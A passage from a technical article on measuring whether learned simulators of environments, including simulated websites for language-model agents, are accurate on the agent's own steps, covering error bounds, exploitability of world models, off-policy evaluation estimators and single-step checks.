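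*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π′) + ε_oc + ½(*c*_π̂ + *c*_π′) × *H* × ε.

- *J* is a policy's expected total discounted cost in the real environment.
- ε_oc is how much worse π̂ does than π′ inside the simulator. If training found the best policy available there, this is zero or less.
- ε is the simulator's average L1 distance on the log's distribution.
- *H* = γ × (range of costs)/(1 − γ)² converts one-step error into total cost, as in the simulation lemma.
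- *c*_π is the mismatch factor of policy π, the largest value of *D*_π(*s*, *a*)/ν(*s*, *a*) over all pairs, where ν is the log's own distribution.

The proof applies the simulation lemma twice, once to each policy. The lemma uses the simulator's error on the policy's own steps, which the developer hasn't measured. But if the policy visits each state-action pair at most *c* times as often as the pair appears in the log, the simulator's average error on the policy's steps is at most *c* times its average error on the log.

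The two mismatch factors pose very different problems. The developer chooses π′ and can make its factor 1 by choosing the logging policy, in which case the theorem compares the new agent with whoever made the log. A large *c*_π′ only means that the log cannot support a comparison with a policy that behaves very differently from the logging policy.

Nobody can know *c*_π̂ in advance, because π̂ is trained in a simulator that is itself learned from the log. The only safe assumption is the largest factor of any policy that training could produce. Ross and Bagnell expect this worst case to be realistic, because training draws the agent to actions that look better in the simulator than they are. If the agent takes a single action that the log lacks, the factor is infinite.

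If a log covers *N* state-action pairs equally often, every factor is at most *N*, which is why uniform sampling is often the best choice for this one-log procedure. But on a website with millions of pages, *N* is so large that this limit is of little use. Ross and Bagnell remove *c*_π̂ from the bound by using an iterative algorithm that keeps collecting data from the agent.

For costs between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.95 and a deterministic simulator that is 99% accurate on the log, *H* is 0.95/0.0025 = 380 and ε is 0.02. We also assume that training finds the best policy in the simulator, so ε_oc adds nothing.

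| Mismatch factor of the learned policy | Mismatch factor of the comparison policy | Bound on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 380 × 0.02 = 7.6 |
| 60 | 1 | 30.5 × 380 × 0.02 ≈ 232 |

The factor of 60 is the cart page's ratio for the second discount, assumed here to be the largest anywhere. Total costs lie between 0 and 20, so no policy can cost over 20 more than another, and a bound of 232 guarantees nothing. The bound of 7.6 is also weak. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, the simulator could make at most one mistake in 760 logged steps if there were no mismatch, and one in about 23,000 with a factor of 60.

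An agent may still succeed when the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem covers the worst case, in which errors occur exactly where the agent goes and do as much harm as possible. Ross and Bagnell can construct environments where this happens, but most mistakes on a web page do much less harm. A misspelled product name gives the maximum L1 distance of 2 and may not affect the agent's performance at all.

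The bound does show that 99% accuracy on the log, with a mismatch of 60, cannot rule out a very bad agent, because the simulator could be wrong on up to 60% of the agent's steps. The product of *c* and ε is only a pessimistic substitute for the simulator's error on those steps, so it makes sense to measure that error directly. If it were also 1%, the simulator's prediction of this agent's total cost would again be within 3.8 of the truth.

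### What a simulator has to match

L1 distance treats every wrong next state as equally wrong, which is more than most uses require. Dann, Mansour and Mohri, in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, set out four criteria, from the most demanding to the least:

- **Whole trajectories.** For every policy, the simulator produces each sequence of states and actions about as often as the real environment does.
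- **Single steps.** The simulator predicts the next state well for the state-action pairs that relevant policies reach.
- **Policy scores.** Every policy of interest gets nearly the same score in the simulator as in reality.
- **The best score.** Only the highest achievable score has to match.

Their example of an unnecessary demand is a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static fails the trajectory criterion, yet it gives every policy the right score if the static doesn't affect the reward. Matching only the best score is too weak a requirement. A shop simulator might have the correct lowest possible bill, $40, but produce it by applying a discount repeatedly instead of through the member's coupon that the real shop accepts. An agent trained in that simulator would learn the wrong way to get the $40 bill.

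Dann, Mansour and Mohri therefore aim at policy scores, and at the worst case among them:

minimize over simulators the maximum over policies of |*V*_π(real) − *V*_π(simulator)|.

This is a game between a simulator and a policy chosen to make the disagreement as large as possible. Searching all policies directly takes a lot of compute. A version that needs less trains a second network, the critic, to tell real next states from predicted ones, and trains the simulator to make predictions the critic can't distinguish from real states. The resulting guarantee contains a coverage constant, the largest mismatch factor among the policies of interest, so it has the same weakness as Ross and Bagnell's bound when the data don't cover what a policy does.

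To find what the data miss, they turn the search for the worst policy into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The states, actions and transitions are those of the real environment, but the reward for each step is the size of the simulator's error on it. They measure this by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. An agent that maximizes this reward seeks out the places where the simulator is wrong. Their Theorem 9 states that

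largest score gap of any policy ≤ γ × *L* × highest total error that any policy can collect,

where *L* limits how sharply the simulated score can change between nearby states.

The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem only holds in one direction. If the best error-seeking agent finds little error, no policy's score can be far off, though large errors may still be irrelevant to the score, like the television static. The condition on *L* also fits software poorly, because two nearly identical pages, one with the item in stock and one without, can lead to very different results.

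Their experiments on control problems support the idea. In five of them, the training data mostly avoided difficult regions such as ground contact, and the method cut prediction error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the pendulum, error in the difficult region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the better simulator. Part of the gain probably comes from extra data, because the method collected additional samples while ordinary training used only the original biased set.

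In a second experiment, both methods used a million real steps. The ordinary simulator learned from data gathered by an agent maximizing the task's reward. New policies trained only in the error-seeking method's finished simulator came close to the best possible score on all four real tasks, while those trained only in the ordinary simulator failed on three. This is good evidence that the choice of data matters, but few developers could run a million steps on a website they don't own.

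### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

Exploitation requires the simulator to prefer the wrong policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this the definition: a simulator T̂ is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

*J*_T(π) > *J*_T(π′) and *J*_T̂(π′) > *J*_T̂(π).

In the shop, π checks out at once and π′ first enters the code again. If each extra click slightly reduces the reward, π scores higher in the real shop and π′ scores higher in the simulator. The definition describes an opportunity to exploit this difference, regardless of training. Whether an agent does so depends on how hard it searches.

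Such opportunities are almost unavoidable. The paper proves this for environments with finitely many states and actions, provided the available policies include at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Every simulator then reverses the order of some pair of policies, unless it orders all of them correctly or gives them all the same score. Keeping only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

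The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of agents, and a simulator can rank them all correctly, as happened with the eight policies in *PrimeSim*. But the paper gives no simple condition that guarantees a correct ranking.

A reversal may be too small to matter. The paper therefore calls a simulator ε-exploitable only if the real environment prefers π by more than ε while the simulator prefers π′ by more than ε. Let δ be half the largest L1 distance over all state-action pairs. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count, is no longer than

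*H*(ε, δ) = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

(This *H* is a number of steps, unrelated to Ross and Bagnell's.) For a tolerance of ε = 1 and a worst one-step error of δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is

½ × [2 + √400] = 11 steps.

A discount of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 steps, which is too long. A 20-step horizon would be safe only if the worst error were at most about 1 in 361.

δ is the error on the single worst pair, so it can't be determined from held-out accuracy. On the cart page, the simulator is right about the second discount only 10% of the time, so δ is at least 0.9 and the safe horizon is about 2 steps. If the simulator is always wrong on even one pair, the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. This favors short rollouts, but the formula is too cautious to set their length in practice. In four three-state examples with a discount factor of 0.9, it could rule out only reversals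 larger than 5.6 to 8.8 points, depending on the example, while the largest actual reversals were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35.

### Objective mismatch

Long before language models simulated websites, control researchers had noticed that an accurate model does not always lead to good decisions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch" because developers train the simulator to predict accurately but then use it to choose actions that earn high reward.

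Researchers trained 1,000 simulators of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot, and compared each simulator's likelihood score with the reward a planner earned using it. On expert recordings, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data from across the whole state space, this relation largely disappeared.

In one test, they started with a cart-and-pole simulator that let a planner reach a reward of 176. They then adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of the validation data. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The validation data came from the planner's own earlier runs, so checking a simulator on an agent's past behavior isn't always enough. A small change to the simulator can change what the agent does next, and a likelihood score doesn't show which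 errors affect a decision.

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts 46 papers on the problem into four families. Distribution correction mostly reweights the data toward what the current policy does. Value equivalence, the most common family, trains the simulator to produce the right scores even if its states are wrong. Control as inference derives the objectives for the simulator and policy from one probabilistic model. Differentiable planning trains both through the planner, toward the same goal.

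Wei and colleagues also quote a version of the simulation lemma with a separate term for how far the policy has moved from the logging policy. With a discount of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.01 between the two policies adds about 107 points to the bound, even though no two scores can differ by more than 40. As with the mismatch factor of 60, the theory is not enough here, and the effect has to be measured.

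According to Yu and colleagues, developers of recent video simulators have run into objective mismatch again without using the earlier work on it. Many report image quality or physical plausibility and then make claims about planning or training, but few test alternative actions or exploitability. The table lists the measurements that would support each kind of claim.

| Intended use | Quantity to measure | Errors that do little harm |
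|---|---|---|
| Ranking finished agents | Mean maximum rank violation, and the real shortfall of the agent ranked first | An error that shifts every agent's score equally |
| Reporting one agent's success rate | Gap between that agent's simulated and real success rates | Wrong details that don't change whether the task succeeds |
| Finding out why agents fail | How often each type of failure occurs, in the simulator and in reality | Wrong details that don't change the type of failure |
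| Looking ahead before an action | Whether the simulator correctly orders the results of several actions from the same real state | An error that affects every candidate action equally |
| Training an agent | Error on the states and actions the agent reaches during training, weighted by its effect on the score, and the trained agent's real score | Errors in places the agent never goes, even while it explores |

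## Estimating the error from existing logs

A developer can learn a good deal about a simulator's error on an agent's actions before the agent acts in the real environment. The developer can easily collect the agent's choices by showing it a logged page, with the history that led there, and recording the action it picks without executing it. The developer can then check how often the log contains the same choice, and use the logged results to score the simulator on the choices that match.

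### How much of the agent's behavior the log contains

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of the agent's steps that have enough near matches in the log. Computing it requires a distance between state-action pairs, a largest distance that still counts as near, and a minimum number of matches. The choice of minimum can change the result a lot. In 1,000 logged steps on the cart page, all three of the agent's actions occur, so a minimum of one match gives 100% coverage. A minimum of 50 gives 40%, because a second discount appears only ten times in the log.

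*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, avoids the cut-off by scoring a candidate action by its mean distance to the *k* nearest logged actions. For real systems, it advises taking the state into account as well. Otherwise a second discount looks familiar even if the log contains only first discounts, because the distance between two identical actions is zero. Checking each variable separately has the same weakness, as the Avoid-T task in *AnyGoal* showed.

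A density measure estimates how common each state-action pair is in the log. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) fits an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to the logged pairs. It then averages the log-likelihood of the pairs (*s*, π(*s*)), where *s* is a state from the log and π(*s*) is the action the new policy chooses there. A low average means the policy picks unusual actions in familiar states. The average doesn't measure whether those actions later lead to unfamiliar states. Adding states from simulated rollouts helps, although a faulty simulator may produce pages that the real site would never show.

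Distances make sense for a robot's joint angles, but they are much harder to define for web pages or commands. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that two observations differing only in a negation can be close in a general-purpose text embedding, which represents meaning as a list of numbers, and still lead to entirely different results. "In stock" and "not in stock" are an example. Comparing clicks by their coordinates is also unreliable, because two clicks a few pixels apart may hit "Save" and "Delete", and two clicks at opposite ends of the screen may hit the same button in different layouts. Comparing the label and role of the clicked element is safer.

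*TAPO* (2026), a training method for search agents, treats two information-seeking tool calls as equivalent when their arguments are similar enough. This is reasonable for search queries, since two differently worded queries can be requests for the same fact. It would work badly for purchases, because an order for 1 item and an order for 10 have almost the same text.

Any such distance can be partly tested by checking whether pairs of logged steps that it counts as near have similar real results. If the results often differ, the distance is missing something, such as whether a discount is already active. This test works only where the log has data. Elsewhere, disagreement among several simulators trained on the same log can flag unfamiliar steps, but the simulators may all make the same mistake.

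### Reweighting the logged errors

Coverage shows where the log has evidence. To turn that evidence into an estimate of on-policy accuracy, start from the weighted average for the agent and multiply and divide by the log's frequencies:

on-policy accuracy = sum over all pairs of *D*_agent(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*)

= sum over all pairs of *D*_log(*s*, *a*) × *w*(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*),

where *w*(*s*, *a*) = *D*_agent(*s*, *a*) / *D*_log(*s*, *a*).

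The last sum is an average over the log. With *n* held-out steps, the estimate is therefore

(1/*n*) × sum over logged steps of *wᵢ* × *cᵢ*,

where *cᵢ* is 1 if the simulator predicted step *i* correctly and 0 otherwise. The importance weight *w* makes a logged step count for more if the agent produces it more often than the logging policy did. Its largest value is the mismatch factor in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

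| Action on the cart page | Weight | Logged steps in 1,000 | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check out | 0.35/0.90 ≈ 0.39 | 900 | 34.65 points |
| Change quantity | 0.05/0.09 ≈ 0.56 | 90 | 4.75 points |
| Apply the discount code again | 0.60/0.01 = 60 | 10 | 6 points |

The contributions add up to 45.4%, the accuracy on the agent's own steps, although every observation came from the old log.

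The estimate is much less certain than the size of the log suggests. A standard rule of thumb is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative:

*n*_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the cart page, the effective sample size is 1,000²/36,164 ≈ 28. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ten logged steps that apply a second discount. The simulator gets about one of these right, and one more or one fewer correct prediction would move the estimate by 6 percentage points. The effective sample size is only an approximate guide to precision because the formula ignores how often the simulator errs. The actual standard error here is about 6 points, and testing about 70 of the agent's own steps in the real shop would give the same precision.

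Effective sample sizes can be far smaller. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (2026), the effective sample size fell to about 0.3% of the log, equivalent to about three records per 1,000, in a setting where the logging policy concentrated heavily on a few items.

The same weights can estimate the error in a simulated score, which matters more than accuracy for many uses. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, apply them to the exact equation behind the simulation lemma. In the notation used earlier,

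*J*(π) − Ĵ(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × average over the log of *w*(*s*, *a*) × [V̂(*s*′) − E_sim V̂(*s*′)].

The V̂(*s*′) in the brackets is the simulated value of the next state recorded in the log, and E_sim V̂(*s*′) is the average value of the states that the simulator predicts.

### When the log has no example

If the log contains no second discounts, the weight for that action has a zero in the denominator, and there is no result to multiply it by. The formula still returns a number because it sums only over steps in the log.

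That number depends on an arbitrary choice of what to divide the weighted sum by. Dividing by the number of steps gives 39.4%, which in effect counts every missing step as an error. Many people instead divide by the sum of the weights, which is called self-normalized or weighted importance sampling, because the result is usually more stable. Here it gives 98.5%, which is right only if the simulator does as well on second discounts as on everything else. The true accuracy could be anything from 39.4% to 99.4%.

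The average weight is a better check for missing actions than the effective sample size. The average should be close to 1, and here it is 0.40, which shows that 60% of the agent's actions have no counterpart in the log. The effective sample size is still 986 out of 1,000, because the remaining weights, 0.385 and 0.55, are nearly equal.

Yu's two environments showed that more refined statistics can't fill this gap. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) uses a similar construction to prove a limit on all offline algorithms.

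### Why weights explode over many steps

On a single page, the weight is a ratio of two action probabilities. For a whole episode, the weight is the product of these ratios:

*w*(episode) = product over steps *t* of π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) / π_log(*aₜ* | *hₜ*),

where *hₜ* is the history at step *t*. The environment's own transition probabilities appear in both the agent's episode and the log's, so they cancel. Nobody needs to know how the website works to compute the weight, which is the main attraction of this method.

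But if the agent is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 actions, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million. For example, a crawler might choose between two links at random on each page, while the agent always takes the first. About one crawl in a million would match the agent for all 20 steps and get a weight of about a million, and the rest would get zero. A log of 10,000 crawls would most likely contain no match.

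Marginal density ratios avoid the product. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) weights each state by the ratio of how often the agent visits it to how often the logging policy does, regardless of the route. With actions included, this is the same ratio *D*_agent/*D*_log as for the cart page, but taken over all pages.

Weights on state-action pairs can be far smaller than the product of per-step ratios. Suppose an agent clicks "Search" with probability 0.8 on every page, the logging policy does so with probability 0.4, and each new page depends only on the last click. After the first step, the agent is on a search page twice as often as the logging policy, and once there it is twice as likely to click "Search" again. The largest weight for any state-action pair is therefore 4, however long the episode, while the product of 20 ratios can reach about a million.

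Estimating the ratio takes more work, because the developer has not seen the agent's real visits. The usual approach relies on a balance condition: the agent can be at a page only if it started there or arrived from another page. For any function *f* of a state and an action, the correct weights must satisfy

E_log[*w*(*s*, *a*) *f*(*s*, *a*)] = (1 − γ) E_start[*f*(*s*₀, *a*₀)] + γ E_log[*w*(*s*, *a*) *f*(*s*′, *a*′)].

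The agent chooses *a*₀ on a logged starting page and *a*′ on a logged next page, so the equation can be computed from the log and the agent's choices. An algorithm searches for weights that satisfy the condition for many functions *f* at once. It doesn't need the logging policy's action probabilities. However, the log must cover every state-action pair the agent reaches, and the state must contain everything that affects what happens next.

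For a web agent, the second requirement often removes the gain. If the state is the complete history, each state can be reached in only one way, so the marginal ratio again equals the product of action ratios. Marginal ratios help only if a shorter description can safely replace the history, such as the contents of the cart, the total and whether a discount is active.

### Doubly robust estimates

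Another way to limit the damage from large weights is to predict the simulator's accuracy and use the log only to correct the prediction. Let *q*(*s*, *a*) be a model's estimate of how likely the simulator is to be right on a given step. The doubly robust estimate is

average of *q* on the agent's steps + average over the log of *w*(*s*, *a*) × [*c* − *q*(*s*, *a*)].

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or *q* is correct. If the weights are correct, the second term removes any bias in *q*. If *q* is correct, *c* − *q* averages zero for every pair, so wrong weights add no bias.

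On the cart page, suppose *q* is 95% for checkouts and quantity changes but 50% for second discounts. Its average on the agent's steps is 68%, and the weighted correction of −22.6 points brings the estimate to 45.4% again. But a poor *q* can add noise. This one raises the standard error from about 6 points to 9.5, and even a perfect *q* would lower it only to 5.7. The estimate also still depends on the same ten steps. If the log had none of them, there would be no correction for second discounts, and we would have no way to tell that 50% was a bad guess.

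*Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the equivalent one-step formula for rewards, where *r* − R̂ takes the place of *c* − *q*. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the idea to sequences. Working backwards from the end of an episode, each step's estimate is

DRₜ = V̂(*sₜ*) + ρₜ × [*rₜ* + γ DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)],

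where ρₜ is the ratio of action probabilities at step *t* and Q̂ is the predicted total reward after taking action *aₜ*. Each DRₜ₊₁ contains its own ratio, so the product of weights is still there. It now multiplies prediction errors instead of whole rewards, which helps if the predictions are good.

*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) replaces the product with the marginal ratio. In the notation used here, its approach amounts to

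*J*(π) ≈ Ĵ(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × average over the log of *w*(*s*, *a*) × [*r* + γV̂(*s*′) − Q̂(*s*, *a*)].

This estimate is accurate if either the ratio or the predicted values are accurate. If the predicted values come from a learned simulator with the right rewards, the second term equals the simulator's score error from Voloshin, Jiang and Yue's equation. The estimate is then the simulated score plus a correction from the log.

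### Checking a simulator or relying on one

Off-policy evaluation can measure how wrong a simulator is on the agent's steps. People also use learned simulators for off-policy evaluation, by running the agent in the simulator and reporting its score there as an estimate of its real score. *WorldGym* (2025) does this for robots. It trains one video simulator on recordings from many tasks, runs each policy in it, and averages the results. One reason to evaluate policies this way is that a simulator can learn from recordings made with different goals and rewards.

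The developer trusts the simulator only in the second case. Papers on both cases use the same terms, so a claim of accurate off-policy evaluation may mean only that simulated scores matched real ones for a particular set of agents. Such a match supports using the simulator for similar agents, but a new agent's simulated score is no evidence that the simulator predicts that agent's steps correctly.

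Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested simulators in this second role with the DOPE benchmark, described in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. For each task, they gave each method a log and 10 to 96 robot-control policies, then compared its estimates with scores from at least 1,000 episodes per policy in the original physics engine. The model-based methods trained a network to predict the next state and reward, then ran each policy inside it. The main alternative was fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict a policy's total reward without predicting states.

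On tasks from the RL Unplugged collection, both approaches clearly beat importance sampling methods, including two based on marginal ratios. Conditions there were favorable because the logs came from agents that explored while learning, and the policies under test had been trained on the same logs. On tasks from the D4RL collection, the logs were narrow or human-generated and the policies had been trained elsewhere. Rank correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.25, and importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked policies better than one version of fitted Q-evaluation. No method was close to perfect on either collection.

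The methods also failed differently. When one of the simulators did badly, it gave all policies similar scores, which is easy to notice. Fitted Q-evaluation tended to give poor policies very high scores, which is more dangerous when someone has to choose a policy.

### Training the simulator on reweighted data

Weights can also correct a simulator's training. In *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulator on a loss with three terms. The first is the ordinary prediction error on the whole log. The second is the prediction error on only the steps where every action so far matches the policy under evaluation, divided by the share of episodes that match up to that point. The third penalizes differences between the simulator's internal representations of matching and non-matching steps, so that what it learns from one group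 carries over to the other.

They tested the result on a cart balancing a pole, using 1,024 logged episodes from a policy that acted randomly 20% of the time. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated score.

| Method | Episodes of about 23 steps | Episodes of about 190 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.86 | 194.5 |
| Ordinary simulator | 0.125 | 0.754 |
| Simulator trained with all three terms | 0.078 | 0.412 |
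| The same simulator with a doubly robust correction | 0.021 | 1.359 |
| Simulator trained without the ordinary loss on the whole log | 0.123 | 41.80 |

The correction helped a lot in short episodes but did harm in long ones, where logged actions rarely match the evaluated policy at every step. If a random action matches the policy half the time, as it would with two possible actions, the chance of a match is 0.9 at each step. The chance of a full match is then 0.9²³, or about 9%, over 23 steps and about two in a billion over 190. The rarity of full matches also explains why dropping the ordinary loss worked so badly over 190 steps. On a more realistic simulation of HIV treatment, the reweighted simulator was only slightly better than the ordinary one, with a relative error of 0.062 compared with 0.067.

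Voloshin and colleagues didn't want to rely on one set of weights. They chose the simulator that does best against the least favorable combination of weights *w* and value function *V* from a given set:

minimize over simulators the maximum over *w* and *V* of |average over the log of *w*(*s*, *a*) × [E_sim *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*′)]|.

If the set contains a suitable pair of true weights and values, the error in the simulated score is at most γ times the result. The weights leave out the factor 1 − γ, so the bound has no 1/(1 − γ) term. On a cart-and-pole task, training this way reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten compared with ordinary likelihood training.

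They also showed that reweighting makes no difference if a simulator can store a separate prediction for every state-action pair and the log contains each pair at least once. Weights matter when the simulator must trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others, because they determine which errors it makes. A large language model may face fewer of these trade-offs than the small networks of 2021, but no weighting can teach it about actions missing from the log.

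### Recent work on language-model agents

Long text actions make the ratios more extreme. Liu, Xiong and colleagues measured the weights on four benchmarks where language-model agents answer questions, do simulated science experiments, perform household chores and shop. When they replaced half the evaluated agent's actions with random ones, the logarithm of an episode's weight reached a magnitude of 18 to 35, depending on the benchmark. A magnitude of 35 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

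They then compared six estimators in six configurations. Their own estimator, ADWM, is a learned simulator that predicts a compressed representation of the next observation, which the agent reads before choosing its next action. The "direct method" predicts scores from logged states.

| Estimator | Mean rank correlation with real scores | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
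| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The evidence that the classical estimators failed is convincing, especially since they received action probabilities that a developer would often lack. Even the 0.48 for weighted importance sampling is partly an accident, because a single episode carried nearly all the weight and some of the apparent agreement came from numbers too small for the computer to distinguish.

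ADWM's success is harder to judge. Five of the six configurations compare only five versions of one agent, which differ in how many of their actions are random. In one of these configurations, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.91 to 1. The best evidence comes from the sixth, which compares ten policies from two differently trained agents and has a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1. ADWM also steers each predicted observation toward futures in which the evaluated agent's later actions are likely. A real website's response doesn't depend on what the visitor will do later, so good rankings from this simulator are weak evidence of its accuracy on single steps.

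Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace probability ratios with similarity between answers. They use human ratings of an older model's answers to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers. They score the new answers with an automatic judge and use the old ratings to correct its scores, as in a doubly robust estimate. The weights for this correction come from optimal transport, which matches new answers to old ones so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible. With GPT-4 as the new model and one of two ways of combining small judges, the error in the estimated win rate was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for the doubly robust estimate and 0.414 for importance sampling.

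The method assumes that the old answers cover the new ones in the embedding space, and that the judge's error changes smoothly across it. The second assumption could fail badly for a simulator. The method would probably match a second discount to first discounts on full-price carts, where the simulator is right. If the simulator's accuracy there is 99%, the estimate for the agent on the cart page would be 98.8% instead of 45.4%. Because the weights always add up to one, even a poor match produces an estimate that looks reliable, so anyone using the method should also report the matching distances. Xiang and colleagues also leave multi-turn interactions to future work.

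### What real logs leave out

Most of these formulas require the probability with which the logging policy chose each action. Logs of human decisions don't contain these probabilities, and Fu and colleagues note that they can also be impossible to record when a system mixes machine learning with hand-written business rules. Developers then train a model to imitate the logging policy and use the model's probabilities instead, but small errors in them multiply over the steps. Liu, Raghu and colleagues prove that if each estimated probability is off by at most a fraction δ, importance sampling over *H* steps can be too high by a factor of up to (1/(1 − δ))^*H*, which is about 8 for δ = 10% and *H* = 20.

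*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that online shops and music services can often record the exact probabilities of the actions their systems choose. With true importance weights, the study got more accurate importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates than DOPE did with weights estimated by imitation.

A script's action probabilities are known exactly, but a script that always clicks "Check out" gives every other action a probability of zero. A language model that always picks its most likely output has the same problem. Crawlers that click at random are the best source of logs for reweighting, provided they record how many options they had. But if an agent always takes the same link on a page with 50 links, a crawler's click on that link gets a weight of 50 for that step alone.

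With language-model agents, it may be unclear which action to record. Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe an episode in which the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." while already at the garbage can. That command was not among the 29 the game allowed, so the software substituted "go to cabinet 1", which shared two words with it. The simulator has to predict the result of the executed command. Computing the correct weight requires that command's total probability, summed over every text the software would have converted into it, and nobody can list all of those texts. The researchers therefore used the language model's probability of the executed command instead.

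Even exact action probabilities can't correct for deleted failures, or for private information such as the stock emails in the earlier example.

### When the log is enough

Let *u* be the share of the agent's steps with too few real matches in the log, and *A* the contribution of all the other steps to the weighted accuracy. On-policy accuracy must lie between *A* and *A* + *u*, apart from sampling error. If *A* exceeds the required accuracy by a comfortable margin, such as two standard errors, the log is enough to accept the simulator on single steps. If *A* + *u* falls short by the same margin, the log is enough to reject it. Otherwise, the decision requires new data.

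Suppose the cart-page simulator needs an on-policy accuracy of 95%. If the log contains ten second discounts, the estimate is 45.4% with a standard error of 6 points. That is too rough for most other purposes, but it is enough to reject the simulator. To reach 95%, the simulator would have to be right on more than nine in ten second discounts, and it was right on only one of the ten in the log. If the log contains no second discounts, the accuracy could be anywhere from 39.4% to 99.4%, so the developer has to try some second discounts in the real shop.

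Each result applies to only one version of the agent. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that a simulator trained on one agent's data failed to match a new agent's real rollouts. If the agent's training continues, *u* and the weights need to be recomputed.

New data should first cover the steps that are unmatched or have very large weights. A hundred real attempts at a second discount would reduce that action's contribution to the standard error to about 2 points. The shop would have to record about 10,000 more steps by ordinary visitors on its cart page to collect that many attempts.

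## Checking single steps on actions the agent chose

The most direct way to measure on-policy accuracy is to test the simulator on the agent's own steps in the real environment:

1. Run the current agent in the real environment, with as much randomness in its choices as it has during training.
2. At each step, record the history so far, the action that the environment actually executed, and the result.
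3. Give the simulator the recorded history and action, and have it predict the result.
4. Score the predictions with the same rule that produced the held-out accuracy, and compare the two figures.

The share of correct predictions is the estimate, with no need for importance weights.

The scoring rule must stay the same because changing it can affect the result more than changing the simulator does. *EnvSimBench*, for example, tests language models as simulators of software tools. When an action failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always correctly predicted that the stored data would not change, but its response matched the tool's exactly in only 15% of cases because it left out the structure around the error message.

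### Starting each prediction from the true history

The test uses the true history so that one fault doesn't count twice. If the simulator got the page after a second discount wrong and continued from it, the order confirmation would show the wrong total too. If it starts from the real page instead, it will probably get the confirmation right.

Single-step checks and held-out tests both give the simulator the true history, so accumulated error can't explain a gap in accuracy between them. If the environment hasn't changed since the log was recorded, any gap beyond sampling error must come from the states and actions that the agent produces.

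*EnvSimBench* also gives the simulator the complete stored state and the code of the tool that the agent calls. If a developer can run the test both with and without the full state, the errors that disappear when the simulator receives it come from failing to track hidden facts, such as stock levels.

Good single-step accuracy doesn't guarantee useful rollouts. Cheung (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tracked a simulator's one-step error and planning success during training. The first pass through the data cut the error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. The next fifteen checkpoints cut the error by another 15%, but error and planning success were almost uncorrelated across those checkpoints (−0.01).

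### Splitting the results

An average over all steps depends heavily on what the agent happens to do. Seven language models in *EnvSimBench* predicted the stored state correctly for 99–100% of tool calls that left it unchanged, but for only 10–23% of calls that changed it. The best model scored 42.3% overall because three quarters of the benchmark's calls change the state. If an agent spent 90% of its calls looking things up, and its other calls resembled the benchmark's, the same model would score

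0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 23% = 92.3%,

and would still be wrong about most purchases and deletions. Results should therefore be split by type of action, at least into actions that change something and actions that only read.

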